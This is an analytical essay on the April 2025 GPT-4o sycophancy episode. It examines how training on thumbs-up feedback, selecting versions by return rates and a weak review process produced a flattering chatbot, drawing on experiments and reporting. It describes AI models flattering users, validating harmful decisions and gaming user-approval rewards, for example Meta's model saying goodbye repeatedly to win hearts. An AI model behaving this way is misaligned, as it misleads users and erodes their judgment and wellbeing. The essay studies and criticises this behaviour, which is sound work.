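The argument so far assumes that b is positive, meaning that users approve of flattery. The best experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026), which reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute taken from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read one reply that either endorsed the writer's actions or agreed with the forum. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They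 were randomly assigned to a version that took their side or one that didn't.

The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Written reply, tone varied | Written reply, supposed author varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
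| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted their source more. A warm tone made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were right or how willing they were to make amends. Half of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with three quarters of the rest. Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair, which suggests many were rewarding what they took to be good advice. OpenAI would receive a thumbs-up from such a person as a sign that the reply was helpful.

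None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, however, so some of the preference for sycophancy may be a dislike of condemnation. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that for the live chat they told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The first version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, but few commercial products behave like the second. A harsh tone doesn't seem to explain the preference. In the first experiment, some participants read a warm, friendly reply that told them they were in the wrong, and the warmth made no significant difference to how highly people rated the replies.

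The preference is also fairly small. A difference of 0.46 on a seven-point scale is about 8% of the scale's range, whereas the thumbs signal in the invented example above separated the two replies by 0.7 on a range of 1. If the real signal separated them by only 0.08 and the primary signal still separated them by 1, the thumbs weight would have to exceed 0.93 for the flattering reply to score higher. The comparison is rough, because developers can rescale rewards. But it suggests that users' taste for agreement probably didn't outweigh a strong primary signal unless OpenAI weighted that taste heavily, so the primary signal matters at least as much as the thumbs.

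In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ratings from a product rather than an experiment, using more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs or take over their moral judgments and personal decisions. This category is broader than sycophancy, though it includes chatbots that "confirm" a user's persecution story or spiritual mission. Such conversations received thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief also scored above average, but those in which people had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its judgments scored well below, often because they had come to regret it. Users seem to rate this kind of reply down only once they notice the damage, and most ratings are given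 too early for that.

The researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different reply, so the data show only a correlation. OpenAI defended the signal by saying that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That may well be true of wrong code or a broken link, but a flattered user has no reason to give a thumbs-down.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies took over the user's judgment about as often as randomly picked ones would have. If OpenAI's primary signal likewise neither rewarded nor penalised flattery, then a in the formula was close to zero, and so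 was the threshold a/(a + b). Almost any weight on the thumbs signal would then have increased flattery, which would contradict OpenAI's claim that the primary signal had been holding flattery in check.

### A similar mixture at Meta

The public experiment most similar to the April update is one by Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users did this for about one in a thousand messages. The researchers added this reward to two existing ones for helpfulness and safety, at a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and kept the other weights fixed. They then deployed the three resulting models to real users, for at least a million prompts each.

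| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models trained on users' heart reactions became more "positive and bubbly", with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They also started saying goodbye. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. When hearts were given the most weight in training, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still talking.

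The goodbyes from Meta's chatbot are a clear, documented case of a reward built from users' reactions producing behaviour that the designers neither requested nor wanted, even though the reward's weight was only 0.3. In that respect, Han and colleagues' results are some of the best support for this reading.

The Meta team should have roughly expected a more cheerful model, since they had chosen hearts partly because they tended to accompany encouraging, positive replies. The April flattery looks more like this cheerfulness than the goodbyes, because it was an exaggerated form of what the signal measured rather than an odd side effect. The Meta team did not measure sycophancy, so their results can't show how much of it a similar mixture would produce.

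### Whether "emergent" is the right word

OpenAI later wrote that sycophantic behaviours had "emerged" in GPT-4o. An engineer might object that nothing emerged, because if the reward favoured flattery, training did what it was supposed to do, just as a thermostat set to 30 degrees is working properly when the house gets too hot.

Shapira and colleagues partly support the objection. They use the term "specification failure" for a reward that is meant to track correctness, for instance by checking whether a program passes its tests, but favours wrong answers. If a reward is instead learned from people's preferences, and people prefer agreement, then a reward that favours agreement reflects those preferences accurately. The researchers therefore describe sycophancy as "a feature of the preference distribution". On that view, the learning worked, and the problem was what OpenAI gave the model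 to learn from.

The objection is correct that training did not malfunction, but the reading needs "emergence" only in a modest sense. In this sense, a behaviour emerges if nobody specified it and it arises from the combined effect of the training signals. Philosophers sometimes reserve the word for properties that nobody could deduce from the parts, even in principle, and machine learning researchers often use it for abilities that appear suddenly as models get bigger. Neither of these senses fits the April update, since anyone who had the reward scores for a good sample of replies could have estimated the covariance between flattery and reward and predicted whether training would increase flattery.

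By that standard, the example with two harmless changes is a case of emergence, but the example in which the thumbs signal acts alone hardly is, because one signal produced one predictable effect. Whether the word fits therefore depends on OpenAI's claim about combined changes, which is the part of its account that most needs the missing ablations.

Even if nobody specified the April flattery, someone may have expected it or been content to have it. Meta's cheerful tone was also unspecified, in that nobody wrote a rule requiring exclamation marks, but the team had good reason to expect it.

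### How deep the disposition went

On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". The other objection is that if a few sentences of English could do that, training may not have given the model much of a disposition.

A disposition shows itself only under certain conditions, and it can be blocked without being removed. A glass packed in foam is still fragile. If training has inclined a model to flatter, the model may stop when its instructions forbid flattery and start again when someone deletes those instructions. A prompt fix could therefore succeed whether the disposition is deep or shallow.

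Experiments confirm that instructions can override much of a model's default behavior. Shapira and colleagues got both agreeing and correcting replies from the same models by changing only the system prompt, and Cheng and colleagues used the same method to make GPT-4o either an uncritical ally or a stern critic. Since a prompt can push one model to either extreme, the model's behavior under a prompt is little evidence of how it would behave without one.

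McLaughlin's remark about the launch prompt raises the more awkward possibility that the original prompt caused some of the flattery. In that case, the Sunday fix removed a cause rather than covering up a disposition. The claim that nobody wrote an instruction to flatter would also need qualifying, because somebody wrote an instruction that had that effect, presumably without meaning it to. That would still be an accident, but it would have happened in writing the prompt rather than in training.

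OpenAI's decision to replace the whole model suggests that the problem was in the weights as well as the system prompt, and in its first postmortem OpenAI promised to refine its "core training techniques and system prompts". But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure and might have gone back to the older model as a precaution, before it knew whether the weights were at fault.

OpenAI could settle whether training or the system prompt produced the flattery by running the April model with the previous version's system prompt, running the previous version with the April prompt, and measuring the flattery in each. If the April model was more flattering with both prompts, training had produced the disposition. If both models were more flattering with the April prompt, the explanation in terms of reward signals would be mostly irrelevant. The experiment would require no retraining and probably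 no more than a day's work, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

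## The case that OpenAI chose the behaviour by choosing its metrics

On this reading, OpenAI's decisions about what to reward in GPT-4o's training and which version to release amounted to choosing the flattery. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, made many versions, and released the one that users liked best and came back to most. Since people tend to approve of flattery and return for more, a company that keeps selecting for approval and return visits will end up with a flattering model, even if everyone who works there dislikes flattery.

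OpenAI could have chosen the behaviour by choosing its metrics even if nobody asked for a sycophantic chatbot. The claim holds only if OpenAI used those metrics and using them changed which model people got.

### How OpenAI came to count return visits

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, joined OpenAI in 2022 after working at the consumer technology companies Dropbox and Instacart. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," he said. Until then, OpenAI had cared about whether its researchers' demonstrations impressed people, and Turley recalled colleagues asking why it would matter if anyone used ChatGPT.

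By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Engineers built the candidate versions from slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. One candidate, HH, beat the other finalists partly because of its return rate.

In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal similarly reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) that training on users' feedback had greatly increased engagement, which OpenAI tracked on internal dashboards of daily active users. Someone who worked on the model called the increase "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump".

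*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reposts the full article, describes a training method that OpenAI called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side and asked which they preferred. OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal.

Thumbs clicks may well have entered reinforcement learning for the first time in April, but by this account OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on another form of user approval since before its launch. In the longer postmortem, OpenAI mentioned side-by-side preferences only as something it looks at in A/B tests. If it was also training on them, its A/B tests partly measured how well the model had been trained to win them, so a win was weak evidence that the answers had improved.

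Engineers had some warning of this. Before the launch, versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one version did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously in LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one. According to the article Low reposted, OpenAI kept using the signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The gap between popularity and test scores doesn't prove flattery, since people may reasonably prefer clearer or friendlier answers, but it should have made engineers wonder what users were responding to.

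### Named and anonymous sources

The evidence comes from people and documents of quite different standing.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has tracked how often people use ChatGPT since early 2023 | Turley, by name |
| OpenAI used thumbs clicks as a reward and looks at "usage patterns" in A/B tests | OpenAI's longer postmortem |
| Return rates were an important measuring stick by April 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who cite nobody in particular |
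| Users were more likely to return daily to HH | Four unnamed employees |
| OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' side-by-side choices | Unnamed people involved in the training |
| OpenAI promoted GPT-4o's daily-user figures to its staff | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |

The link between return visits and the choice of HH therefore depends on anonymous employees. OpenAI has said only that it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", without saying whether those signals included return visits. The employees' account is still probably true, because four people gave it, it fits the kinds of data that OpenAI says it collects, and the company's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended paying attention to return visits rather than denying it.

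None of these sources claims that OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flatter people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries compare OpenAI to someone turning a dial that increased usage, but they write that the company "inadvertently" destabilised some users.

### Reward, selection criterion and business goal

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were a training reward, return rates were a criterion for choosing between versions, and revenue was a company goal. Saying that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to maximise engagement conflates the three.

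OpenAI admits using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in training, so the clicks changed the model itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that on the Monday of the rollback, the teams working on ChatGPT found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked. This is a firmer diagnosis than the longer postmortem's "early assessment", though the reporters do not identify their source. If it is right, it supports the case that OpenAI chose the behaviour, because someone had to set that weight.

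Return rates could affect only which version OpenAI released, because the company had to finish a version and give it to users before it could measure whether they came back. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters at either newspaper have said that the company trained the model on return visits or time spent. In May 2025 Lambert described the A/B tests as measuring "engagement time", but OpenAI's phrase was "usage patterns", and the Times's sources spoke of people returning daily. A user can return every day and spend almost no time on ChatGPT, for example by asking one quick question each morning.

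Choosing between finished models can push in the same direction as training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares this choice to a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt earns either 0 or 1. A training step then amounts to changing the weights only if the change would improve the objective. A company that releases an update only when its retention figures improve applies the same rule to a whole model.

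How strong is the effect? Suppose that candidate versions vary in both flattery and return rate, that both follow a bell curve, and that the correlation between them is ρ. If a company picks the version with the highest return rate out of N, the expected flattery of its choice, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

ρ × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For five finalists, m(5) is about 1.16. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, the winner would on average be 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate, which puts it ahead of about 72% of them. Testing a hundred versions instead of five would raise the figure only to 1.25.

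A single round of selection therefore has a fairly weak effect. But OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If it had chosen each one this way, and each new batch of candidates had varied around the previous winner, the total shift would have been about 2.9 standard deviations. The final model would have been more flattering than 99.8% of the original candidates, without anyone having approved a large change. The five rounds are hypothetical, because the sources describe this kind of selection only for the April update.

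Users noticed a sudden change in April, which five small steps would not explain. The signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better explains why OpenAI had such a flattering version to release. Return rates may explain why it picked that version over the others.

Whether OpenAI chose the behaviour by choosing its metrics depends on what the final candidates it rejected were like. If one of them was just as capable and less flattering but brought fewer people back, OpenAI gave up candour for return visits, knowingly or not. If all of them flattered users about equally, the return rate made little difference to how flattering the released version was. OpenAI has published nothing about how the rejected versions behaved, though it has since built a test for sycophancy and could run it on any it kept.

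Revenue is less directly tied to the model's behaviour than clicks or return visits are. ChatGPT's income came largely from subscriptions, and Lambert points out that more usage raises OpenAI's costs. Because subscribers paid a fixed monthly price, OpenAI had a commercial reason to want them to keep coming back and renewing, but much less reason to want long sessions. In August 2025, OpenAI itself wrote that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will "decide to subscribe for the long haul".

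OpenAI also aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and missed, then fell short of several monthly sales targets in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Nearly every company has growth targets like these, and they do not show that anyone adjusted a reward signal to meet them. But they help explain why OpenAI would see a rise in return visits as good news rather than something to investigate.

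### Whether OpenAI designed the personality

The system prompt is the closest thing to a written instruction in this episode. After McLaughlin said that the launch prompt had had unintended effects, Simon Willison asked whether anyone had copies of the old and new prompts. The X user @elder_plinius, known for getting models to disclose their instructions, had captured both, and Willison compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025).

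Before the fix, the prompt instructed ChatGPT to adapt to the user's "tone and preference" during the conversation and to "Try to match the user’s vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." It also called for natural, authentic conversation and "genuine curiosity". The replacement instructed the model to engage "warmly yet honestly", keep a professional manner, and "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

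Willison later added an update saying OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" phrase in the old prompt did not cause the sycophancy, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction already in place cannot by itself explain a sudden change in April, although a model newly trained to please people might follow it more closely. OpenAI's denial, as Willison reports it, covers only that phrase, whereas McLaughlin was talking about the whole message.

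The prompt does show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's personality, which the company has never hidden. In the short postmortem, OpenAI wrote that it had "designed ChatGPT’s default personality" to be useful, supportive and respectful. The friendly tone was also deliberate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had helped over several years to turn a cautious, robotic voice into that of a warm, empathetic friend.

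Designing a model to be warm is still different from designing it to flatter. A doctor can talk casually with a patient and still refuse the prescription the patient wants. Most of the old prompt concerned this kind of warmth, which OpenAI kept in the new prompt while forbidding flattery. The old prompt's word "preference" is harder to excuse, since a model that adapts to what users would prefer to hear is close to sycophantic by definition. Matching a person's tone can also do harm without praise or agreement, for instance when the person is manic. The prompt is good evidence that OpenAI wanted people to feel at ease with ChatGPT, but it does little to show that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to praise their bad ideas.

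### Choosing a measure and choosing its effects

Lambert made the best argument against this reading within days of the rollback. He was surprised by how many respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the change intentionally and reversed it only because of the reaction. He thought they were attributing "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error" to malice. He had talked to leading people who train models' behaviour at several laboratories, and said user retention "isn’t remotely on their radar". They had more immediate problems, such as deciding what a model should be willing to discuss.

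Lambert may be right about the people who trained the model but wrong about OpenAI as a whole. In the Times's account, published six months later, engineers made the candidates, and a product team under Turley cared about return rates. An engineer who never thought about retention could have built HH, and someone else could have preferred it because its users came back. Lambert's evidence still counts heavily against the cruder idea that the people training the model were trying to hook its users.

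Another, more general objection is that choosing a measure does not mean choosing everything that follows from it. Suppose a hospital judges its surgeons by how many of their patients die, and some surgeons start refusing the riskiest cases. It would be unfair to say that the hospital chose those refusals, unless it learned about them and kept judging surgeons exactly as before.

OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence on later models, and it added a score for sycophancy to the training of GPT-5. But it never stopped using user approval as a reward. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from May 2025, noted that OpenAI did not promise in its longer postmortem to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It quoted the technology executive Emmett Shear, who argued that a model trained on a signal from users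 "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS".

The remedy in the short postmortem could also allow sycophancy to continue. OpenAI blamed short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. That should help only with people who enjoy a flattering answer and later regret it. If OpenAI judges long-term satisfaction partly by whether people keep coming back, it could count a person who has grown dependent on ChatGPT as one of its most satisfied users.

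### OpenAI's reply and the "Code Orange" memo

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In its August 2025 post on what it optimises for, it said it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that "less time in the product" is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is "useful enough to come back to". It also began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions, and it withdrew the April update within days, although users had returned to that version more often than to competing versions.

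Two months after that post, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows* explains that OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red to show how urgently it needs to improve a product. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen". He said the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with several goals, one of which was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

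The memo fits badly with the word "healthy" in the August post. The reported goal was a number of people, so someone who opened ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet would count as much as someone who could no longer get through a day without it. The reporters described only one of the goals, though, and others may have dealt with users' wellbeing. OpenAI could also meet the target by attracting new users rather than making existing ones more attached. Nothing reported from the memo contradicts the post's statement that OpenAI does not aim for time spent.

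The claim that return visits show usefulness is weaker. In April, HH brought people back more often than the other finalists, and OpenAI decided within days that it was bad for users. In October, Turley was worried that a model OpenAI considered safer was not connecting with users. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) also reported that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement, though it gave no figures and its writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor. Both times, the usage figures seem to have conflicted with OpenAI's own judgement of what was good for users. This is what one would expect from the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people said they were more likely to reuse a sycophantic model.

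Usefulness surely affects return visits too, since few people return to a tool that never helps them. By October, sycophancy had changed, but many users also found GPT-5 cold, and Google's Gemini was growing quickly. A fall in return visits could have come from any of the three, which is also a reason not to treat return visits as a measure of usefulness.

OpenAI's best evidence is that it withdrew HH. A company that valued return visits above everything else would have tried harder to keep the model, perhaps by changing only the system prompt. But a company that cared only about growth might also have withdrawn it, because the loudest users were mocking it and the press had picked up the story. According to the article Low reposted, OpenAI also declared a code orange over sycophancy that spring, the same level of alarm it gave slow growth in October, and put more people and money into understanding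 the problem.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a better test, because the company tried to retire GPT-4o, a popular model, and replace it with one it had deliberately made less agreeable. After an outcry, it quickly gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI finally withdrew the model in February 2026, partly because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, so withdrawing it had little effect on usage.

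The October memo shows that OpenAI still wanted more daily users after learning that selecting for them could make ChatGPT sycophantic. It came six months after the April update, so it cannot show what anyone intended then, and nothing reported from it suggests that Turley proposed to gain users by bringing the flattery back. In December, Altman declared a "code red". Schechner and colleagues report that he told staff, in the memo announcing it, to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now have the benefits. He may be right, but if the same training makes ChatGPT sycophantic again, OpenAI will have known the risk.

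## The case that the review process failed

OpenAI put HH, the version that became the April update, through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, A/B tests and hands-on trials by its own experts. If any of these had stopped the release, few people outside the company would have encountered its flattery. The case against the review process is that the automated tests and A/B tests could not detect sycophancy, and the experts who noticed something wrong had no formal power to stop the launch.

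### What each check could catch

OpenAI used its offline evaluation scores as a proxy for how useful people would find a model. The scores helped to decide which candidates became finalists, but OpenAI uses the word "blocking" only for its safety evaluations. It says the offline tests of behaviour "generally looked good". That is plausible even for a sycophantic model, because a personality test might score whether replies are friendly and clear, and HH's may well have been both. To catch flattery, someone has to write prompts that invite it, such as a bad business plan presented with obvious pride, and mark enthusiastic answers down. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, although the Model Spec's example of the overpraised haiku is nearly one.

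The safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them tested whether the model would refuse to help a dangerous user. A sycophantic model mostly harms the person it is talking to, who usually means no harm to anyone. The test questions about suicide and health came closer to covering this risk. But the user in the notorious message about stopping medication announced a decision rather than asking about one, and a test made up of questions could easily miss that kind of case.

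Two other kinds of safety work might have helped. OpenAI was testing for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but mainly to track its progress rather than to hold back releases. It also used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and for risky new products. OpenAI does not say whether HH went through red teaming, and HH may not have, since OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

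OpenAI continued to focus on bad actors after launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The A/B tests recorded what users liked and how often they came back. Bad results would presumably have stopped a candidate model from being released, but good results didn't rule out flattery. OpenAI concluded that these tests "didn’t have the right signals". It could have added a signal for sycophancy by grading a sample of the replies, as it did that summer in its early A/B tests of GPT-5.

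Hands-on testing had the best chance of catching the problem. The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, and they spent a lot of time checking whether each candidate model's replies felt helpful and respectful. Some of them noticed a problem, but OpenAI treated their opinion as advice at the time.

Outside the release process, OpenAI was also studying the related problems of emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects the user's manner or views. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. Still, the finding was a reason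 to be wary of a model whose main attraction was that people kept coming back to it. By April, OpenAI had not turned any of this research into a test that a new model had to pass.

### The launch decision

OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between two kinds of evidence. It had good offline scores and users who liked the model, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it launched because of the positive signals from users.

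Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a stronger warning. According to one member of Model Behavior, the team that ran the vibe check, the team said that HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. But the reporters write that when the time came to decide, "performance metrics won out over vibes".

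If the worry was sycophancy, the users' approval and the testers' complaints were both reasons to worry more, though the two accounts present them as conflicting. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI initially gave HH a 10% chance of being seriously sycophantic, and that testers complain about 60% of sycophantic models and 20% of others. Their complaint triples the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, raising the probability to 25%. Now suppose that 80% of sycophantic models do well in A/B tests, against 50% of others, because people like flattery. The good result multiplies the odds by a further 1.6, raising the probability to 35%.

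The calculation assumes that testers and users react independently to a given model, and nobody knows the true rates. But the direction of the result depends only on flattering models doing better in A/B tests than other models. If they do, HH's popularity should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about sycophancy. It would have been reassuring about a different complaint, such as the model having become rude or confusing.

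A lot depends on what the decision-makers thought the complaint was. If they had heard only that the tone was different, it would have been fairly natural to reply that users seemed to like the new tone.

### Whether anyone flagged sycophancy

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn’t explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. That is hard to reconcile with the existence of a Slack channel about sycophancy.

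Both statements could be literally true. OpenAI's denial covers only the hands-on testing, and in the same sentence OpenAI admits that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The Slack channel may have been one of those discussions. The testers might also have described sycophancy without using the word. "Over-the-top language" is a complaint about style, and someone summarising the feedback could have classed it as a comment on tone, but the phrase also fairly describes flattery.

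It is also unclear when the channel was opened. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention it before they describe the launch decision, but they don't date it. If Model Behavior opened it because of HH, OpenAI's sentence is close to misleading, even with the qualifier "explicitly". If the channel was about GPT-4o in general, OpenAI's account is more credible.

The accounts also differ on how widespread the doubts were. OpenAI mentions "some expert testers", while the reporters, citing one team member, attribute the objection to the team as a whole.

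Neither side is impartial. The article appeared seven months after the launch, when OpenAI already faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and people who doubted a decision tend to remember their doubts as clearer than they were. OpenAI had a motive to make the warnings sound vague, because overruling a vague worry looks less reckless than overruling a precise one. But three people described the channel, and inventing it would have been risky because a Slack channel leaves records.

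Most likely, members of Model Behavior recognised the sycophancy and called it that among themselves, but the people who decided on the launch heard only a weaker complaint about tone. In that case, OpenAI's process failed to pass on what its best testers knew. It would be worse for the company if the decision-makers had heard the word "sycophancy", because then the testing had worked and they ignored it, releasing the model knowing that it might break a published rule. The channel's creation date and the notes from the launch meeting would probably show which happened, but OpenAI has published neither.

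### Shipping a fault and causing one

The main objection to blaming the review process is that HH was sycophantic before testers first used it, and blocking its release would not have changed that. A failed review explains how the model reached the public, but the cause of the sycophancy has to be sought in the reward signals and in how OpenAI chose among its candidates.

That is right about the final review, but OpenAI also relied on tests much earlier. A sycophancy test during the separate trials of each change might have shown that the thumbs signal was rewarding flattery, when the signal was still easy to drop. If the changes did serious harm only in combination, the problem would have shown up when engineers tested the combined model. Either way, they would have had a reason to change the training. The missing test therefore helps explain how HH turned out as well as how it got released.

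The psychologist James Reason, who studied disasters in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the mistakes people make shortly before an accident. Latent conditions are weaknesses that earlier decisions about design, procedure or priorities have left in a system, where they may do no visible damage for years. In April 2025, the active failure was OpenAI's decision to launch the update despite its testers' doubts. The latent conditions were that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, had built its safety checks around malicious users, and had given its expert testers no veto.

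Reason's work also explains why several checks can give false comfort. If four independent checks each missed a certain fault 30% of the time, all four would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But if the offline tests, safety tests and A/B tests were each almost certain to miss sycophancy, the chance of all four checks missing it would be about 30%, the rate for hands-on testing alone. Even this is too optimistic, because OpenAI could still release the model after testers found the fault. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had thought it had "all the right ingredients in place", which may have been true for most faults.

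OpenAI knew sycophancy was a risk before it released HH without a test for it. It had written a rule against sycophancy and discussed the risk, and by Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account it was already working on evaluations. It had extensive tests for other parts of the Model Spec, such as privacy and which instructions a model should put first, and a competitor, Anthropic, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. No company tests for everything it knows could go wrong, so the missing test alone doesn't show that someone at OpenAI decided updates could keep going out before it was finished. They may have gone out without anyone making that decision.

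OpenAI is responsible for its priorities, so it can fairly be criticized for not having a test for flattery. But it was building a tool to detect flattery, which is evidence against the idea that it wanted its chatbot to flatter people, since it would then have had little reason to build one.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In the longer postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, to let volunteers try some models early, and to explain its updates properly.

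Of its promises, OpenAI has best kept the one about explanations, the reform that Willison found most significant. In April 2025, users got only a line about subtle changes. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default models in August 2026, it published a separate system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), which includes results that had got worse. OpenAI now also corrects these documents publicly. In a change log at the top of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it says it revised some health scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly.

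The promise about volunteers was weaker, since OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase only "in some cases". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing that model. This feedback is useful, but partners trying out a model for work are unlikely to tell it about their marriages. Ordinary users who volunteered might, and they could explain in words what a thumbs-up doesn't show.

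OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports results from a sycophancy test the company built, with prompts that resembled real conversations that might draw out a bad reply. The slower "thinking" model scored 0.040, the fast model 0.052 and GPT-4o 0.145, where lower is better. Both GPT-5 models improved greatly on GPT-4o, but OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced both scores, some of the gain may come from GPT-5 having learned to avoid what that grader penalizes. The card also sets no score at which OpenAI would have refused to release the model.

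Comparable figures for 2026 are harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, has no sycophancy score among its safety results, and the August card for ChatGPT's default models has no section on sycophancy. September's GPT-6 Astra card has no score in its chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI may still run the test privately. It has stopped publishing other tests once nearly every new model passed them, and it gives that reason in the GPT-6 Astra card for dropping two tests of prompt injection (hiding instructions in a document or web page to hijack a model). It gives no such explanation for sycophancy in the chapters listed above.

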